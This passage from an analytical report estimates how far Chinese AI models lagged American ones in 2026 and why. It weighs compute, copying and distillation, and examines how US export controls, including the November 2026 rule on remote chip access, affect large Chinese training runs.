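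Newer estimates of the overall gap vary for the same reasons. CAISI, the American institute, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of which used questions that developers could not have trained on. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary ECI score for K3 and compared it with K3's result on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index. Bloomberg Intelligence expresses the gap as a percentage, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

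| Comparison | Date | US lead |
|---|---|---|
| AI Index, top models (Lynch) | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks (CAISI) | May 2026 | about 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence (ChinaTechNews) | June 2026 | 6% |
| Kimi K3, preliminary ECI (scaling01) | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence (China Daily) | October 2026 | about 3% |

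The shortest lag comes from an index that gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, K3's strongest areas. The estimates of four to eight months cover a wider range of abilities and are a better guide to the general gap in mid-2026. Even these estimates depend on timing, because the lag is smallest just after a Chinese release and grows until the next one.

### Why performance differs less than compute

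A developer with a tenth of the compute is not ten times worse. Compute at the frontier grows 4.8 times a year, or tenfold in about 18 months, so a developer with a tenth as much would be 18 months behind if compute were the only source of progress. But training methods also improve, and a developer that adopts the latest ones gets more from the compute it has. If, for illustration, better methods are worth another factor of three each year, the lag falls to about 10 months. Chinese developers would then have to be only about twice as efficient as American ones to reduce it to seven months.

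Training compute and performance are only loosely linked across individual models. Grok 4 used about 100 times as much training compute as the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and both were released in July 2025. Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the ECI and the Qwen model scored 145.3, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used almost the same compute as the Qwen model but scored only 139.6. This is some evidence that Alibaba was more efficient than OpenAI at that scale, though the uncertainty intervals for these two models' scores overlap slightly.

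*Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways developers with little compute could compensate: inventing better methods faster, copying other companies' methods, and distilling their models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps these developers more than it helps rivals with more compute.

Chinese companies have invented efficient methods. DeepSeek developed a form of attention that needs less memory and a kind of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. As Lin pointed out, scarce compute gives developers a reason to look for savings that richer ones can ignore. However, Epoch AI doubts that Chinese companies innovate faster overall, because testing ideas takes compute and some methods bring larger gains at larger scale. Google and OpenAI produced many of the most important advances, including the first reasoning models and the transformer architecture behind today's language models.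 American developers can also adopt what Chinese companies publish, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

Copying is a better explanation. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of its speculative figure for o1. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, said at the January discussion that Chinese teams can usually reproduce an idea within months once someone has shown it works, but that too few people take risks on unproven ideas.

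Epoch AI objects that copying takes time and cannot make up for a tenfold gap in compute. That is probably right, but the calculation above assumes only that copying keeps Chinese methods close to current ones. The spending data are less clear. A company that copies should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs, which is true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai.

Distillation mainly helps the developer that is behind, so it is the strongest candidate for explaining the remaining difference. It can work with little data, since about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its model Claude. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's finding that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

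DeepSeek's experiments show that distillation is powerful but limited. The company distilled R1 into several smaller Qwen models and tested them on competition mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
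| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller models kept most of R1's skill in mathematics but lost much of its performance on science questions. Across broader sets of tests, Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, though less than tenfold. One example is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of that model's training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction.

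A several-fold saving would more than cover the factor of two. But no public evidence shows how much distillation contributed to any Chinese flagship. K3 is excellent at code and weak at mathematics, which fits distillation but would also fit heavy reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

### Whether the gap is widening

Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, warned the same January 2026 meeting that "our gap might still be widening". Tang argued that because most American models are closed, the success of Chinese open models can make China look closer to the frontier than it is. Anthropic's Mythos Preview supports the point about hidden models. According to scaling01, Anthropic staff had access to it by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

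Tang spoke before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and Moonshot released K3, and the later evidence is mixed. Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages show a rapidly narrowing gap. On the ECI, K3 lags by about five months, compared with an earlier average of seven, but thezvi's *On Kimi K3* notes that K3's preliminary score is exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. scaling01 found no point at which the Chinese and American trends would cross. On the same trends, a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's release. That projected lag is about twice the five months measured by looking back from K3.

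The compute gap is more likely to widen in the near term. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, while China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. Epoch AI thinks the performance gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months, which is longer than the average lag on the ECI but well within the range since 2023.

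## How do US export controls affect the count?

US export controls limit which AI chips Chinese developers can buy and, since November 2026, which they can rent abroad. The controls probably explain little of the American lead at 10^25 FLOP, because a run of that size needs only a few thousand chips, but they matter more at 10^26 FLOP.

### Controls on chips, equipment and memory

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rule covered a chip only if it had both high processing speed and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia therefore made the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower connections, and kept selling to China. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry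 and Security (BIS), extended the rule to the H800.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's peak speed but fast memory, which made it better suited to running models than to training them. In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data.

Policy on finished chips then changed direction several times. In April 2025, the US government required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. It agreed to grant licences in July, and in August Nvidia agreed, as a condition, to hand over 15% of the revenue. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which matches the H100's peak speed and has more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing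 Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January, with officials reviewing applications case by case. The rule limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the quantity shipped for use in the United States, and requires buyers to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

A Chinese company could not avoid these rules by installing its own chips in another country. In May, BIS (2026) issued guidance confirming that exporters need a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips go. But BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that export controls did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally import.

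### The rule on remote access

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies access to a "significant" volume of computing power. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Officials decide applications case by case.

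The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after it receives the chips, and the owner or operator may then need the licence. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media. ByteDance could therefore still rent chips to choose videos for TikTok users, but training a large language model on those chips would require a licence.

According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by Morrison Foerster, another law firm, the threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across all the chips that the data centre provides to these companies. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold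 is about 760 H100s. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives rounded equivalents of 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

Data centres that operate as a single network count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster among linked sites. A developer might still rent smaller blocks from unconnected operators. It could use these to run experiments and serve users, but a large training run needs its chips to exchange data constantly.

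A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

Some deadlines come later. Data centres that already provided significant computing power to the affected companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives that deadline as 17 February 2027. Qualifying shipments already in transit may arrive until 21 December 2026.

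### How many chips a large run needs

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s performs about 3.4 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. The table applies the same assumptions to other runs. The costs use Denain and Wu's rental prices, and the last column shows how long each run would take on 750 H100s, roughly the most a data centre can provide without a licence.

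| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Rental cost | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 880 | $3–6 million | 4 months |
| Lower threshold | 10^25 | 2,900 | $11–21 million | 13 months |
| Kimi K3, if trained on 36 trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10^25 | 6,400 | $23–46 million | 2.4 years |
| Higher threshold | 10^26 | 29,000 | $105–210 million | 11 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 146,000 | $530 million–$1.1 billion | 53 years |

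A Chinese developer could thus still train a model of K2's size on unlicensed rented chips, but hardly one of K3's size.

On paper, Huawei's Horinger site could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days with 36% of its capacity. The site has only 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Memphis, so a much larger run would be harder to match there. Colossus 2 could train a model of Grok 4's size with about an eighth of its chips.

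### Obstacles to a run on Chinese chips

Most AI developers have built their training code around Nvidia's software. They have to adapt that code to use Huawei's chips, and any inefficiency means the run needs more chips or more time. If the Horinger chips reached 20% of their peak speed instead of 40%, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 72% of the site for 100 days.

Larger training runs are harder to keep going, because one failed chip can stop thousands of others until engineers restart the run from a saved copy. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 29,000 H100s would stop about every 1 hour 45 minutes. Huawei's chips are slower than the H100, so the same run would need more of them and have more parts that could fail.

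Training on Huawei's chips has had mixed results. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra on 8,192 of its own processors, using more than 10^25 FLOP, about a tenth of the computing power needed for the higher threshold. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, and had gone back to Nvidia's. Pangu Ultra shows that Huawei can complete a large run on chips and software it designed itself, but other developers may find it much harder.

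Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving users. A developer that made one 10^26 FLOP run a year, and split its research compute between final runs and other work as Z.ai or MiniMax did, would need 35,000 to 65,000 H100s all year round for research, plus more chips to serve its customers.

### Where China's chips come from

Huawei's output in 2026 is under 4% of Nvidia's. The controls on equipment and memory directly affect this figure by limiting how many advanced chips Chinese factories can make and how much fast memory Huawei can attach to them. Huawei also acquired chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through an intermediary. The November rule makes this harder by narrowing the ways chip designers from restricted countries can show a foreign factory that their designs are exempt.

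**Smuggling** brought about 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, according to the median estimate, or roughly a third of the country's total. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because there are no public records of smuggled chips. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. That would be about 1.4 million H100e, near the top of the range, at the ratio of power to computing in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. The number would be lower if many of the chips were older and less efficient, and SemiAnalysis' figure may include chips that arrived in 2026.

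ChinaTalk estimated that **rental abroad** provided over a third of China's computing power. Nvidia began restricting this supply before the government did. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that Nvidia's partners faced a 51% non-Chinese quota. Meanwhile, the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million.

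The new rule immediately affected rentals. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after it. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand (cited in 陳, 2026, *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*).

陳 also reports, citing The Information, that Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. An hour on a B300, a Blackwell chip, cost $7.72 at the end of October, according to a price index quoted by The Business Times. At that price, the deal would have bought about 19 million chip-hours, enough for roughly 6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% of peak speed. That is nearly three times the plausible figure for K3 in the table, although Moonshot would probably have used some of the time for experiments.

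If China lost all its rented chips, it would still have about 1.8 million H100e, roughly 60 times what a run of 10^26 FLOP needs. But the loss would hurt some developers more than others. Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers, so it could not simply switch to hardware that Alibaba or Huawei owns.

### Did the controls cause the gap?

Epoch AI's fitted trend for China's largest training runs slows in October 2021, a year before the first general controls on AI chips. This is evidence that something other than those controls contributed to the slowdown. But the fit allows only one change in growth rate, so it could not show a further slowdown after 2022. Chinese developers had started from a low base, and some slowing was likely once they had caught up. The evidence from timing applies less to Huawei, because the United States had begun restricting the company's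 access to foreign chip factories by 2020.

The controls are a weak explanation for the small number of Chinese models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. DeepSeek trained V3 on its 2,048 H800s in less than two months, and at the same speed those chips would have reached 10^25 FLOP in under six months. Renting enough H100s for a run that size would have cost $11 million to $21 million, which any leading Chinese developer could probably have afforded. Scarce chips may still have led DeepSeek to choose a smaller model, since a six-month run would have left its H800s unavailable for other work.

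A training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $105 million to $210 million, which is a serious obstacle for the smaller companies. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent a comparable amount on all their research computing in a year. Even with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, neither could have paid for such a run without giving up most of its experiments. Lack of money is a less convincing explanation for Alibaba and ByteDance. They may have preferred to spend on serving customers, or they may have been unable to get enough chips in one place.

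The trade in restricted chips is the best evidence that supply matters too. Companies that lacked only money would not pay smugglers or rent chips in several countries. Moonshot's recent growth also suggests that supply matters. Between K2 in July 2025 and K3 in July 2026, its training compute probably grew three- to sevenfold, compared with 2.9-fold a year in Epoch AI's trend for China. According to The Information, as cited by Cornelißen, overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to developing K3. Moonshot evidently had the money and ambition for a much larger run once it had access to foreign chips.

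### The delays of November 2026

Reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot are the first indication of how the new rule might affect the count. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but missed that date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story based on anonymous sources, attributes the delay partly to OpenAI's and Anthropic's better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but one source said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

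The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can hardly be the main reason that a model due that month was late. Nvidia's earlier limits on rentals could have contributed, though the story does not mention them.

Chips matter more directly for Moonshot. The company expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. Sources cited by 陳 say Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027 and domestic capacity could not fill the gap. This is a worst-case forecast. Moonshot has already rented more chips in Europe, and its suppliers can apply for licences.

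Moonshot also faces the crackdown on distillation. In September, Anthropic said it had found nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that appeared to come from distillation campaigns, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among the companies responsible. Moonshot had denied in July that K3 owed its performance to distillation. 陳 reports that Moonshot has since turned to Google's and Meta's models for training data.

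The two pressures could have opposite effects on the number of large Chinese runs. A chip shortage makes large runs harder. Losing access to a stronger model's outputs removes a way to improve with less compute, which gives a developer a reason to use more training compute if it can get the chips. A late release therefore doesn't necessarily mean a smaller run. GLM-5.5, for example, could still cross 10^25 FLOP, but in 2027 instead of 2026.

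### Whether the controls help China's chip industry

Supporters of the controls argue that they preserve the American lead by denying China the best hardware. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the new rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". In May 2025, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure that had encouraged Chinese competitors. Nvidia has an interest in this argument because it loses sales under the controls, but the argument is plausible, since Chinese developers that cannot buy Nvidia's chips become customers for Huawei's, and their engineers help to fix the software for those chips.

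Moonshot may be an example. It had relied on chips rented abroad, but after the November rule it planned to discuss training on Chinese chips. SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese developers to move training back to China and use overseas data centres to serve users.

The controls on finished chips encourage Chinese chipmakers to expand by increasing demand for their products, but the controls on chipmaking equipment and memory slow that expansion. Huawei can already sell to customers who lack alternatives, yet its output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. China had also made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before 2022, so not all of its progress since then is a response to American policy.

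US export controls are likely to hold back the largest Chinese runs in 2027 more than they help, because new factories take years to build. The longer-term effect depends on whether Chinese companies learn to make the equipment and memory themselves. Selling them H200s would reduce the pressure to do so, but would also give them chips good enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP now.
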